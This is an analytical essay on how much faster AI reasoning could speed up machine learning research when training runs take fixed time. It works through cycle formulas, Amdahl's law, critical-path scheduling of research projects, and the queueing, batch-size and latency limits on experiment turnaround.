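# How far faster thinking shortens machine learning research when experiments take time

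## The research cycle and what faster thinking means

Machine learning researchers look for better ways to build, train and test AI systems, mostly by experiment. A researcher has an idea, writes code to test it, trains a model and studies the result. The companies that build the most advanced AI systems already use them for part of this work, and OpenAI has announced a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Such a system might reason and write code many times faster than a person, but it would still have to wait for its training runs to finish. The length of that wait limits how much AI research could speed up once AI systems do most of it.

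A research cycle is one round of research, from idea to result. For example, a researcher might spend three days on reasoning, coding and analysis, then wait two days for a training run, for a cycle of five days. (These figures are illustrative.) The three days are the thinking time, h, which is always measured at human speed. The two days are the experiment turnaround, e, which runs from submitting the experiment to having a usable result, and so includes any time in a queue and the evaluation of the trained model. Thinking speed, s, is how many times faster than a human researcher an AI system does the work that h covers. A higher s shortens only the three days of thinking time.

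### The stages of a cycle

For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers on behalf of the research institute Epoch AI, at a time when AI tools still mostly assisted with code. Owen divides the core of their work into four stages. The first is creating hypotheses, which runs from choosing a direction to making a detailed plan. One interviewee described a good plan as an experiment with two distinct possible outcomes, each of which favours a different hypothesis. The second stage, designing experiments, is mostly engineering. Researchers write a first working version of the code and then make it efficient, debugging throughout. The third stage is running experiments, which means allocating computing power, submitting jobs and watching them for failures. In the fourth, researchers work out whether the results support the hypothesis and what caused them.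 They also read other people's work and talk to colleagues throughout all four stages.

Six of the eight interviewees stressed the importance of planning, the first stage, but it seemed to take little time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One estimated that debugging takes about 70% of coding time, counting everything after the first failure as debugging. These are impressions from one-hour interviews. Owen did not measure working hours and suggested that someone should. If the impressions are roughly right, most of the three days in the example go to getting code to work.

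The stages also overlap. A bug or an odd result during coding leads the researcher to guess at the cause and run a quick test. For one fairly complex training method, an interviewee expected to need about five iterations of debugging. So the three days of thinking time include short waits, for a program to start or a small model to train for a few minutes, that faster thinking does not shorten. The split into h and e is a simplification that counts these waits as thinking, so it slightly overstates the gain from thinking faster.

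Faster thinking directly shortens planning, coding and analysis, but only part of the running stage. One interviewee kept a large spreadsheet of planned experiments and their timetable, and had to consult the scheduling software's documentation to submit them. A fast AI system could do that in moments and could restart a crashed job soon after it failed, but the hardware would still limit the speed of training. The amount of labour to save at this stage depends on the scale of the experiments. Interviewees who ran small experiments barely mentioned running them as separate work, while those directly involved with large ones found it a significant challenge.

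More recently, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work by job. It reports on a workshop that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. It assigns hypotheses, priorities and the interpretation of surprises to research scientists, and coding, monitoring and bug fixing to research engineers. These jobs match Owen's stages only loosely, since the report counts "designing experiments" as scientists' work although most of the coding falls under that heading. The division matters a good deal for which tasks AI systems will take over first, but less for the time spent waiting on experiments, because both jobs consist largely of thinking time and both stop when the next step needs a result that is not yet available.

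### Speed, copies and capability

A laboratory can add AI research labour by making each AI researcher faster, by running more copies of it at the same time, or by making it more capable. Greenblatt and Lifland vary all three in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, a thought experiment about imaginary companies, where they call them serial time, the size of the workforce and the quality of the labour. The three have quite different effects on a researcher who is waiting for an experiment, though people often lump them together in phrases such as "a hundred times more research effort".

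Suppose a project needs four experiments, and the design of each depends on the result of the one before. Toner and colleagues call this serial experimentation, and note that in many fields even the best experts cannot solve a problem by thinking alone. The project has a serial depth of four, meaning that four steps must happen one after another, whatever hardware is available. Ten copies of the researcher cannot start on the second design until the first result arrives. They can pursue nine other projects or test nine variants of the first idea, and both may be worth a lot, but neither shortens the thinking between the first result and the second experiment.

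Copies can share the work within a step when it divides, for instance when two parts of a program do not depend on each other, but each added copy contributes less. Greenblatt and Lifland assume, as a deliberately harsh discount, that a rise from 4,000 to 200,000 researchers multiplies effective labour by 50 to the power 0.3, or about 3.2. The exponent is their guess, but few people who have managed a large project would dispute that returns diminish.

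Greater capability removes steps. A researcher with better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, might settle the question in three experiments instead of four, and a better programmer needs fewer rounds of debugging. The remaining thinking takes as long as before. Of the three, only speed gets the same thinking done sooner when each step depends on the one before it.

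A similar distinction applies to the experiments. Turnaround is how long one experiment takes, and throughput is how many experiments a laboratory finishes per day. In the example, a laboratory that can run ten two-day experiments at once finishes five a day on average. If it doubles its hardware to run more experiments of the same kind, it finishes ten a day, but each still takes two days. Throughput matters for the interviewee with the spreadsheet, whose experiments were planned in advance. Turnaround matters for the four-step project, because extra throughput doesn't shorten the wait at each step. A report that a laboratory now runs several times as many experiments is therefore weak evidence that any single line of research has become quicker.

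### What "50 times human speed" contains

Discussions of automated research often assume that AI researchers will work 50 times faster than humans. Greenblatt and Lifland, for example, imagine 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each matching the best human researchers and working at that speed. Their numbers are close to those in the forecast scenario *AI 2027*, though Greenblatt reports that his own estimates are similar. These figures are all projections for a future system.

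According to a footnote, the speed figure of 50 includes a factor of 3 because AI systems work round the clock. It also allows for better coordination and for handing simple tasks to weaker models that finish them sooner. Dividing 50 by 3 leaves about 17, so raw speed of thought must contribute less than that. Greenblatt does not say how much coordination and delegation contribute, but if together they contributed a factor of 1.5, for example, the system would think about 11 times faster than a person.

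The factor of 3 compares round-the-clock work with a person working eight hours a day, seven days a week. Compared with a forty-hour week, the factor would be 4.2, and the factor left for everything else would fall to about 12.

In the running example, the three days of thinking are three eight-hour working days, or 24 hours of work. A system that thought at human pace without stopping would finish in one day, and at 17 times that pace it would need about 1.4 hours. Going from three calendar days to 1.4 hours is a speedup of about 50, so s should be 50 for a cycle counted in days. That figure already includes the factor of 3 from working around the clock, so multiplying by 3 again would count it twice. The training run doesn't gain this factor because it was already running at night.

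Coordination does take up researchers' time, as the allowance for it assumes. Six of Owen's interviewees discussed the importance of communication in their work, and one described unanswered questions about ongoing projects as "blockers". AI systems that share what they know directly would lose less time waiting for answers. But that gain depends on how a laboratory organises its AI researchers, and a lone system working through one chain of experiments would gain little. Greenblatt also acknowledges that the first AI systems to match human researchers may be slower and fewer than the scenario assumes, if they need a lot of computation to reason well.

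### From tokens per second to research speed

Today's models already show that last effect. They produce text in tokens, short pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. *GPT-6 Astra*, a page from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks commercial models, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 45 to 49 tokens per second in late November 2026. That is about 50 times the speed of someone typing forty words a minute, which is a little under one token per second. This ratio doesn't measure how much faster the model does research, because typing is a small part of research. A person may think for an hour before changing one line, and a model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning to arrive at the same line.

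Astra has five effort settings, which control how much it reasons before it answers. It generates tokens at nearly the same speed at every setting. On the firm's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests in coding, science and office work, its score rises from 43 at the lowest setting to 57 at the highest. The time per task also rises, from 3.1 minutes to 19.2, mainly because the model writes about five times as much.

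Comparing models by tokens per second can also mislead. At its highest setting, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 generates 77 tokens per second, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5*, against 45 for Astra. But it takes 25.5 minutes per task, a third longer than Astra, because it writes more than twice as much text. Both companies have since released successors, and OpenAI claims in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its new models get better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens. If so, those models could finish sooner even without generating text faster.

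Much faster text generation exists. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* listed Celeris-1 at 1,521 tokens per second and K2 Horizon at 1,109, but neither was among the models it ranked as most capable. For a model of given ability, extra speed generally requires more computing power.

In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would need about 28.5 minutes for an average task in a test built from realistic office projects, such as preparing financial models and board presentations. The model wrote about 139,000 tokens per task at 91 tokens per second, which took about 25.5 minutes. The other 3.1 minutes went to running tools, the programs that the model calls as it works. Across the test as a whole, tools took only about 12% of the time. In machine learning research, however, one of the tools is a training run. If the same task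 included a two-day run, the model's own 25 minutes would be less than 1% of the total time.

The time a task takes also depends on the number of turns, which are rounds of writing and acting before the model reads the results. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Opus 5 took about 50% longer on these office projects than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, mostly because it used 103 turns per task instead of 55. Each turn begins with a pause before the first token appears, and Epoch AI's *GPT and Claude show different long-context latency scaling* found that this pause grows with the amount of text the model has to take in. A long research project involves a lot of text, including code, logs and earlier results.

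Converting tokens per second to s requires knowing how many tokens and turns a step of research takes, how long its tools run, and how long a skilled person would need for the same step. The benchmarks report the first few of these for office work and coding, but not the human time, so s can't be calculated from generation speed alone.

### Two intuitions about the wait

One intuition is that thinking even faster saves almost no time once the thinking takes an hour or two instead of three days, because the cycle then lasts about as long as the experiment. The opposing intuition is that faster thinking also reduces the time spent waiting, because a researcher who can do weeks of thinking during a two-day run will come up with better experiments, smaller ones, or ones that can run in parallel.

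Participants at Toner and colleagues' workshop had a broader version of this disagreement. Some reasoned from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science that speeding up one part of a system brings diminishing returns as the other parts become the bottleneck. They were mostly thinking of work that AI cannot do, but a training run that nobody can speed up has the same effect. Others thought AI would multiply the productivity of research as a whole, and expected faster progress to remove each bottleneck soon after it appeared.

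Greenblatt and Lifland support the second intuition by arguing that if a laboratory with the same computers but much slower researchers would get far less done, then one with much faster researchers should get far more done. They accept that this could fail at some extreme, where researchers have already worked out the best experiments to run and more thinking would not help. But they see no particular reason to believe that human researchers, at their present speed, are close to that point. A defender of the first intuition has to explain why they would be, or show that the most important experiments must run one after another and cannot be made much shorter.

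## How much a cycle or a project shortens

Both intuitions start from the same arithmetic. If the experiment stays as it is and the researcher thinks s times faster, the thinking time shrinks from h to h/s, and the turnaround e does not change. The cycle took h + e days before and takes h/s + e days now, so

speedup = (h + e) / (h/s + e).

In the running example, h is three days and e is two. At s = 10, the thinking takes 0.3 days and the cycle falls from 5 days to 2.3, a speedup of 2.17. At s = 50, the thinking takes about an hour and a half, the cycle lasts 2.06 days, and the speedup is 2.43. A researcher who thought infinitely fast would still wait two days for the run, so the speedup cannot exceed 5/2, or 2.5. For any cycle, the ceiling is (h + e)/e, or 1 + h/e.

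The ceiling therefore depends only on the ratio of thinking time to waiting time. In the table, thinking time stays at three days and the length of the experiment varies.

| Experiment turnaround | Cycle at human speed | Speedup at s = 10 | Speedup at s = 50 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 3.25 days | 5.9 | 10.5 | 13 |
| 2 days | 5 days | 2.17 | 2.43 | 2.5 |
| 14 days | 17 days | 1.19 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

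Going beyond s = 10 gains a lot for a researcher with six-hour experiments but almost nothing for one with two-week experiments. For work that mixes the two, averaging the speedups gives the wrong answer. Someone who completes the first and last cycles in the table one after the other needs 20.25 days at human speed and 14.85 days at s = 10, a speedup of 1.36. The average of the two separate speedups, 5.9 and 1.19, is about 3.5. The long experiments take up most of the time, so they largely determine the combined speedup.

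The example counts the short waits during debugging as thinking time, but these waits also matter more as s rises. If they take up a tenth of the three days, the correct figures are 2.7 days of thinking and 2.3 of waiting, and the speedup at s = 50 drops from 2.43 to 2.12.

Tests of how well AI systems do research engineering are mainly evidence about the thinking part of the formula. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that good results on one such benchmark do not reflect real bottlenecks, such as the long wait to learn whether a change to an algorithm improved the model. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) argues that automation could far outweigh the tendency of research to get harder over time, but it also limits this claim to the cognitive side of the work.

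### The gain from a little more speed

A laboratory that already has fast AI researchers will want to know what slightly faster ones would add. At human speed, thinking takes up 60% of the example cycle. Thinking 1% faster shortens that 60% by about 1%, so the whole cycle speeds up by about 0.6%. The same reasoning works at any speed: the percentage gain from 1% more speed equals thinking's share of the cycle at the current speed, which is

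(h/s) / (h/s + e).

At s = 10, thinking takes 0.3 of the cycle's 2.3 days, or 13%, so making thinking 1% faster raises the overall speedup by only 0.13%. At s = 50, thinking takes about 3% of the cycle, and the same change raises the speedup by 0.03%. This rule is exact only for very small changes, but larger increases also add little when s is already high. Doubling s from 50 to 100 raises the overall speedup from 2.43 to 2.46.

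The rest of the cycle is spent waiting, which takes up 40% of the cycle at human speed, 87% at s = 10 and 97% at s = 50. A 1% cut in turnaround therefore shortens the cycle by 0.40%, 0.87% and 0.97% respectively, so the faster the researchers think, the larger the percentage of cycle time that shorter experiments save.

### Amdahl's law

The cycle formula is Amdahl's law in different notation. Some of the workshop participants reasoned from that law. If p is thinking's share of the cycle at human speed (0.6 in the example) and thinking becomes s times faster, the cycle's speedup is 1/((1 − p) + p/s), with a ceiling of 1/(1 − p).

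The law is named after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, whose original paper contains no equations. Amdahl (1967) argued against the idea that computers could advance only by combining many processors. He observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production work went on "data management housekeeping", and that this share had hardly changed in ten years. The housekeeping appeared to be sequential, so extra processors would not speed it up. A special-purpose machine might halve it but was very unlikely to cut it to a third. He therefore put the limit on throughput at five to seven times the sequential rate. Halving the housekeeping would leave it at 20% of the original work, which gives a ceiling of 5, and cutting it to a third would raise the ceiling to 7.5.

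By coincidence, waiting also takes up 40% of the time in the running example. Amdahl concluded that effort spent on fast parallel processing is wasted unless sequential processing improves by nearly as much. The equivalent advice for a laboratory would be to shorten experiments at roughly the same rate as it speeds up thinking.

Similar arithmetic applies when one stage of any longer process gets faster. In chip design, the software company Synopsys has reported reaching validated design code up to 50 times faster on selected work. Wang (2026) warns in *Between Spark and Silicon* that such figures do not mean a chip is delivered faster by the same factor. For example, if the faster stage took up 20% of a project and everything else stayed the same, a 50-fold speedup would make the project only 1.24 times faster.

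The law usually concerns the number of processors. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies that form to AI-assisted work, treating AI agents as the processors and routine subtasks as the work they can divide. Human thinking about whatever is new in the task is the indivisible part. In the cycle formula, by contrast, the AI system does all the thinking and the experiment is the fixed part. Both limits can apply at once, and a laboratory that waits for human approval before each run has to add that wait to e.

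Amdahl's law also has a poor record as a forecast. Leiserson, in *What the $#@! is Parallelism, Anyhow?*, recalls that people used it in the 1970s and 1980s to argue that parallel computing was a bad idea, and that plenty of programs have since run well on parallel machines. One reason is that users took on larger problems. In a note to the 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel points out that larger problems can make the sequential part negligible. *The Novelty Bottleneck* cites the same counterpoint, known as Gustafson's law, that people can use more processors to do more work in the same time as well as the same work in less time.

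This measure gives a very different figure for the running example. Suppose the cycle stays at five days, and an AI system with s = 10 spends three days thinking and two waiting. It does 30 days' worth of human thinking and one experiment, which would take a person 32 days, so the speedup is 6.4. Both 6.4 and 2.17 are valid, but the higher figure counts 27 extra days of thinking as useful output. That thinking is useful only if it leads to something, such as a better experiment or fewer cycles. The two intuitions about the wait differ mainly on whether to count the extra thinking.

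### Projects as networks of tasks

A project usually contains several cycles, and some of its work can be done in parallel. Engineers have had a method for analysing such projects since the 1950s, when DuPont and Remington Rand developed it to plan construction work (Kelley and Walker, 1959, *Critical-Path Planning and Scheduling*). The planner lists every task, estimates how long it will take, and notes which tasks must finish before it can start.

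Two passes through the network then give the timetable. The forward pass finds the earliest time each task can start, which is when the last of its predecessors finishes. The backward pass begins at the project's end date and finds the latest time each task can finish without delaying the project. A task's slack, which Kelley and Walker call "total float", is the time between its earliest start and its latest finish, minus its duration. A task with no slack is critical, because any delay to it delays the whole project. The critical path is a chain of such tasks from the start of the project to its finish.

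DuPont's first full test covered the 393 jobs in building a $10 million chemical plant. Only about 10% of the jobs were critical. The calculations indicated that the company could finish two months early at no extra cost, and two months earlier still for 1% more in direct costs, because only the critical jobs needed extra labour. Seven of the 156 deliveries of materials and designs were critical, and the company's normal scheduling group had failed to identify three of these as critical.

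Kelley and Walker contrast this with the "across-the-board" crash programme that a manager under pressure would probably order. Faster AI researchers resemble such a programme because they speed up all the thinking in a project, critical or not. They do not shorten the running time of experiments. The method accounts for this limit by giving each job a "crash duration", the shortest time it can take whatever the budget. As s rises, each research task approaches a crash duration equal to its experiment turnaround, which is zero for tasks that consist only of thinking.

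When a planner shortens the critical jobs, other jobs become critical, and the planner then has to shorten those too.

Computer scientists use the same idea to analyse parallel programs. *Introduction to Algorithms* (Cormen, Leiserson and colleagues, 2009) defines the work of a computation as the total time of all its steps, and its span as the time along the longest chain of dependent steps. On P processors, a computation takes at least its work divided by P, and at least its span. In one of the book's examples, 8 of 17 equal steps lie on the longest chain, so adding processors can make the computation at most 17/8, or about 2.1, times faster. Leiserson shows that Amdahl's law is a special case of the limit set by the span.

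Extra copies of an AI researcher can shorten a project towards its span, the time taken by its longest chain of dependent steps, but not below it. Faster thinking shortens the span itself, except for the part spent running experiments.

### A worked project

Suppose a team wants to test a new way of selecting training data. Design takes four days of thinking. Two small tests of the method and a rebuild of the dataset then run as parallel branches, each with its own researcher and machines. When all three branches are finished, the team analyses the results, does a larger run and writes up the findings. The durations below are illustrative.

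| Task | Thinking (days) | Running (days) | Duration at human speed | Slack | Duration at s = 10 | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Test 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Test 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Data rebuild | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Analysis | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Larger run | 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Write-up | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

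At human speed, the data rebuild is the longest of the three branches, so the critical path runs through it. The project takes 4 + 6 + 2 + 6 + 2 = 20 days. Test 1 could start three days late, and test 2 two and a half days late, without delaying the project.

Faster thinking changes the critical path. At s = 10 the rebuild takes only 0.6 days, but test 1 takes 1.2 because it still needs a full day on the machine. The critical path now runs through test 1, and the project takes 0.4 + 1.2 + 0.2 + 5.1 + 0.2 = 7.1 days, a speedup of 2.8. With infinitely fast thinking, the one-day test and the five-day run would remain, so the ceiling is 20/6, or 3.3. The formula overstates both figures if it treats the original path as one long cycle with 15 days of thinking and 5 of running. It then gives a speedup of 20/6.5, or 3.1, at s = 10 and a ceiling of 20/5, or 4.

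The switch happens at s = 4, where the rebuild and test 1 both take a day and a half. The project lasts 15/s + 5 days up to that speed and 11/s + 6 days beyond it. The gain from a little more speed drops abruptly at s = 4, because thinking falls from 43% of the critical path to 31%. By s = 10 its share is 15%.

In every network of this kind, a ceiling calculated from the critical path at human speed is either right or too high, because as thinking gets faster, one path can overtake another only if it contains more running time. A laboratory that studies what delayed its past projects will find many tasks like the data rebuild, which mattered because people were slow, but it may overlook short tests that nobody had to wait for.

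Slack also becomes more valuable as thinking gets faster. At s = 10 the rebuild has 0.6 days to spare, in which the AI system can do as much thinking as a person does in six days. It could put twice as much thought into the dataset without delaying the project.

The number of researchers also matters less. If one person did all the thinking, the project would take 25 days instead of 20, even with the tests running in the background. One AI system with s = 10 can match the 7.1 days of a whole team. It prepares test 1 first, then test 2, and finishes the rebuild at day 1.5, shortly before test 1 ends at day 1.6. If it did the rebuild first and test 1 last, the project would take 8 days, because the machine would be idle while the system did less urgent work. The same order would lengthen one person's project from 25 days to 26.

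### Where the method fails for research

The calculation above assumes that the network is known, the durations are certain and the machines are always free. These assumptions are never quite true, and they are less accurate for research than for construction.

Kelley and Walker build their diagram by asking what comes before each job, what comes after it and what can be done at the same time. Even for the chemical plant, about 40% of the plan changed in early 1958 because of design changes and a decision to do most of the subcontracted work in-house. Updating the plan took only about a tenth of the original effort, so frequent replanning was practical. In research, however, nobody can fully answer Kelley and Walker's questions at the start, because the next task depends on what the last experiment shows.

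Later planners tried to put this into the network. Eisner's *A Generalized Network Approach to the Planning and Scheduling of a Research Project* (1962) added "decision boxes", points where the work could take one of several routes, each with an estimated probability. Pritsker and Enlow went further in *Four GERT Views of Planning R & D Projects*, using networks in which a project may never carry out some activities and failure can send the work back to an earlier point. One of their diagrams gives a researcher three attempts at solving a problem, after which the researcher either redefines the problem or moves on to another. They also argue that a second attempt should have different durations and probabilities from the first, because researchers learn. They say that collecting data is perhaps the biggest obstacle to using such networks for research.

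Loops and dead ends can raise or lower the speedup. Suppose the team in the worked project has an even chance of having to return to the design each time it reaches the analysis. On average it then goes through the first part of the project twice. The project takes an average of 32 days at human speed and 8.9 days at s = 10, so the speedup rises from 2.8 to 3.6, because the repeated work is mostly thinking, which a fast researcher does quickly. If the failures appear only after the larger run, the team has to repeat that run as well, which adds another five days of waiting. The averages are then 38 and 14 days, and the speedup is 2.7.

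If test 1 shows that the idea does not work, the team abandons the project after 7 days at human speed or 1.6 days at s = 10, a speedup of 4.4. A laboratory's average speedup therefore depends on how many of its projects fail and how soon. Counting only successful projects could understate the gain.

When task durations are uncertain, the meaning of "critical" becomes unclear, since a task may lie on the longest path in some outcomes and have slack in others. Kelley and Walker conclude that treating durations as probabilistic raises philosophical and mathematical difficulties that they cannot easily resolve. PERT, a related planning method, uses uncertain durations to estimate a project's chance of finishing on time. In *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions*, MacCrimmon and Ryavec (1964) examined the errors that PERT's simplifications introduce, and explored a notion of relative criticalness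 to replace the division of tasks into critical and non-critical.

PERT's errors mostly make the schedule look better than it is. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes a real project in which PERT made poor chances of finishing on time look very good. The bias is large when several parallel paths have similar average lengths and vary a lot, because the project can't finish until the slowest path does. *PERT Completion Times Revisited* lists this effect, in which near-critical paths become critical during the work, as one of two well-documented sources of bias.

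Faster thinking can make a project more sensitive to variation in run times. Suppose the run in test 1 is equally likely to take half a day or a day and a half. At human speed this makes no difference, because the rebuild takes six days anyway. At s = 10, the slower outcome delays the project by half a day, while the faster one saves only 0.4 days because the team then has to wait for test 2. The average delay is only 0.05 days here, but it grows with the number of parallel tests. With ten such tests, at least one will almost certainly take a day and a half, so the team will nearly always wait that long for the full set, even though the average run takes only a day.

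The last assumption, that machines are always free, is probably the least realistic for a laboratory where computing power is scarce. Kelley and Walker admit that "considerations of available manpower and equipment are conspicuous by their absence" from their method, and they adjusted the schedule for shortages afterwards. In one case, a plan required 27 mechanics but only 8 were available, and the adjustment lengthened the critical path by about 20%.

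In the worked project, a shortage of machines can appear only once thinking speeds up. Suppose the team has one machine for all its runs. At human speed, test 1 finishes on day 7, just as test 2 becomes ready, and the project still takes 20 days. At s = 10, the two tests are ready within hours of each other and one must wait, so the project takes 7.6 days instead of 7.1. With one machine, the project also can't take less than the total running time of 6.5 days, which lowers the ceiling on the speedup from 3.3 to 3.1. Wang describes a more severe version in chip design, where an AI agent can generate more candidate designs than the available tools and engineers can check. The number of candidates then rises while the number of accepted changes falls.

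Faster thinking can even make a project take longer. In *Bounds for Certain Multiprocessing Anomalies*, Graham (1966) analysed identical processors that share a set of tasks. Each free processor takes the first task on a fixed list that is ready to start, and works on it without interruption. Graham proved that shortening the tasks can lengthen the whole schedule by a factor of up to 2 − 1/n for n processors, which is 1.5 for two processors and close to 2 for a large number. This is the worst case, and Graham designed his examples to come close to it.

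His result does not carry over directly to a laboratory with different kinds of machine, but the same thing can happen there. Suppose a project's main line of work needs two one-day tests on a small machine and then a five-day run on a large one, with a day of thinking before each. A side experiment needs four days of thinking and then five days on the small machine. At human speed, the second test finishes on day 4, just as the side experiment becomes ready, and the project takes 10 days. At s = 10, the side experiment is ready before the first test ends. It starts on the small machine as soon as that test finishes, while the AI researcher is still preparing the second test, and occupies the machine for five days, so the project takes 12.2 days. Pausing the side experiment would prevent most of the delay, as would keeping the small machine free for the 2.4 hours it takes to prepare the second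 test. With that wait, the project would finish in 7.3 days.

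## Why experiments take as long as they do

The worked projects treated each run as a block of fixed length, but in a real laboratory, turnaround is the total time spent waiting for hardware, starting the job, training the model, evaluating it and repeating any work lost to failures. More chips shorten only some of these stages, and faster text generation by AI models shortens a few.

### Queueing and start-up

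Queue times vary widely between clusters of machines. *BootSeer* (Li, Zhi and colleagues, 2025) recorded every job submitted to one ByteDance training cluster in a week, more than 28,000 in total. Jobs typically queued for about 100 seconds, but in extreme cases they waited several hours. *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (2026) monitored another cluster for ten days. The median wait there was nearly two hours for jobs that needed one GPU, the type of chip that does most machine learning computation, and two days for jobs that needed several. In the running example, a two-day queue before the two-day run would raise e from two days to four and lower the ceiling on the speedup from 2.5 to 1.75.

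These long queues formed while the cluster's GPUs were working at only 29% of capacity, so better scheduling might have shortened the waits without new hardware.

Large runs often skip the queue. *MoFa* (2025), which models the duration of pretraining (the long first phase, in which a language model learns from a huge body of text), leaves out queueing because pretraining jobs have high priority. Giving some jobs priority delays others. At ByteDance, a higher-priority job can take over the machines of a running job, which then has to start again later.

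Once a job has its machines, each one loads the software, installs packages and sets up the model. Li and colleagues found that jobs on more than 100 GPUs usually took six to seven minutes to start, and some took 15 minutes or more. Installing packages and checking the machines took 100 to 300 seconds of this, and initialising the model took another 100 to 200. Every machine has to wait for the slowest. In a job on 1,440 servers, most finished installing packages within 60 seconds but had to wait for the fewer than 1% that took as long as 92 seconds.

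A start-up time of six or seven minutes hardly matters in a run that lasts weeks, unless the job keeps restarting. One ByteDance job on 4,864 GPUs went through 26 full start-ups in 21 hours, ten of them for debugging. At that rate, start-ups would have taken up to three of those hours. Li and colleagues halved start-up time in their tests by storing installed packages for reuse and loading the data needed most often in advance.

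### The number of training steps

At each step of training, the chips process a batch of data and compute a gradient, which shows how to adjust the model's parameters to reduce its errors. The program makes the adjustment, and the next step starts from the adjusted model. The steps therefore have to happen one after another, so training takes the number of steps times the time per step. A run of 100,000 steps at 2 seconds each takes 2.3 days.

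A laboratory with more chips can use larger batches, which reduces the number of steps. The gradient from a small batch is mostly noise, so doubling the batch is almost as good as taking two steps. The gradient from a very large batch is already close to the true one, and doubling the batch again wastes computation. The critical batch size is roughly where one situation gives way to the other. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a trade-off that can take this form:

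steps needed = minimum steps × (1 + critical batch size / batch size)

data needed = minimum data × (1 + batch size / critical batch size)

At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum amount of data. Suppose the run of 100,000 steps uses this batch size, and the laboratory adds chips in proportion to the batch, so that a step takes 2 seconds whatever the batch size.

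| Batch size and number of chips, relative to the critical batch size | Steps | Duration (days) | Computation, relative to the critical batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ | 250,000 | 5.8 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 100,000 | 2.3 | 1 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 1.4 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 53,125 | 1.2 | 8.5 |

The first fourfold increase in chips makes the run 2.5 times faster. The second makes it a further 1.6 times faster, and the third saves about five hours. The run needs at least 50,000 steps however many chips it uses, and those take 1.16 days at this time per step.

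McCandlish and colleagues also proposed a way to predict the critical batch size that takes little compute. It uses a measure of noise in the gradient, which they called the gradient noise scale. In their experiments on images, text and games, the prediction was right to within about a factor of ten. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, measured the critical batch size directly on two open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. They took copies of each model saved at different points in training and trained each copy for another 2 billion tokens at each of several batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the largest one that did about as well as the smaller ones. The gradient noise scale underestimated it by several orders of magnitude. Its derivation assumes a simpler training algorithm than language models use and an unusually well-behaved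 optimization problem.

The critical batch size also changed during training. It started near zero, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues therefore retrained the smaller model, starting with a small batch and doubling it twice. The new run took 43% fewer steps than the original and reached a slightly better result. The same saving would cut the 2.3-day run to 1.3 days, provided the laboratory had enough chips to keep the time per step unchanged.

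The critical batch size seems to depend mainly on how much data a model trains on, and only weakly on the model's size. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) uses a rule from earlier measurements by Zhang and colleagues, in which the critical batch size grows with the amount of data to the power 0.47. Under this rule, a run with 100 times as much data could use a batch 8.7 times as large but would still need 11.5 times as many steps. Near-frontier experiments would therefore take longer than small ones even in a laboratory with unlimited chips. Merrill and colleagues are unsure whether the pattern they observed leads to the same rule.

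Better training algorithms may relax the limit. *Muon* (2025) tested the Muon algorithm with batches from 128,000 to 8 million tokens and found that its advantage in data efficiency persisted, and even grew, at the larger sizes. *Convergence Bound and Critical Batch Size of Muon Optimizer* (2025) gives a theoretical explanation for why large batches might keep working well with Muon. This kind of research shortens other experiments, and AI researchers could do it too.

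### The time per step

Extra chips can also divide the work within a step. A language model consists of layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before, first on a forward pass and then on a backward pass that computes the gradient. Chips that share this work have to exchange data constantly. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how far this work can be divided.

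The usual constraint is bandwidth, the amount of data that chips can exchange per second. As the number of chips grows, each spends more of its time waiting for data. Doubling the number of chips typically makes the run about 1.6 or 1.7 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

Latency sets a harder limit. A chip needs a few millionths of a second to start and finish even a tiny calculation, and a message between chips also takes a few millionths. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 millionths of a second for the two together. A model with 100 of their two-part layers needs at least 400 such operations in sequence, so each training step takes at least 3.6 thousandths of a second, and 100,000 steps take at least six minutes. Actual runs in 2024 were far slower than this minimum. A single calculation on one chip typically took 1 to 10 thousandths of a second, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph called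 latencies "much too small to matter" for runs at that time.

By one theoretical estimate, chips in a three-month run would start to lose efficiency at about 10^28 operations, a hundred times the largest run to date, and latency would rule out runs of more than about 10^31. Both figures could be off by a factor of ten or more. In a simplified version of the model behind them, the largest efficient run is proportional to the square of its duration. Finishing in one week instead of thirteen would therefore lower the limit by a factor of 169, to about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is less than the largest runs of 2024. A laboratory that wants quick answers from near-frontier experiments would thus reach these limits at a much smaller scale than one that can wait three months.

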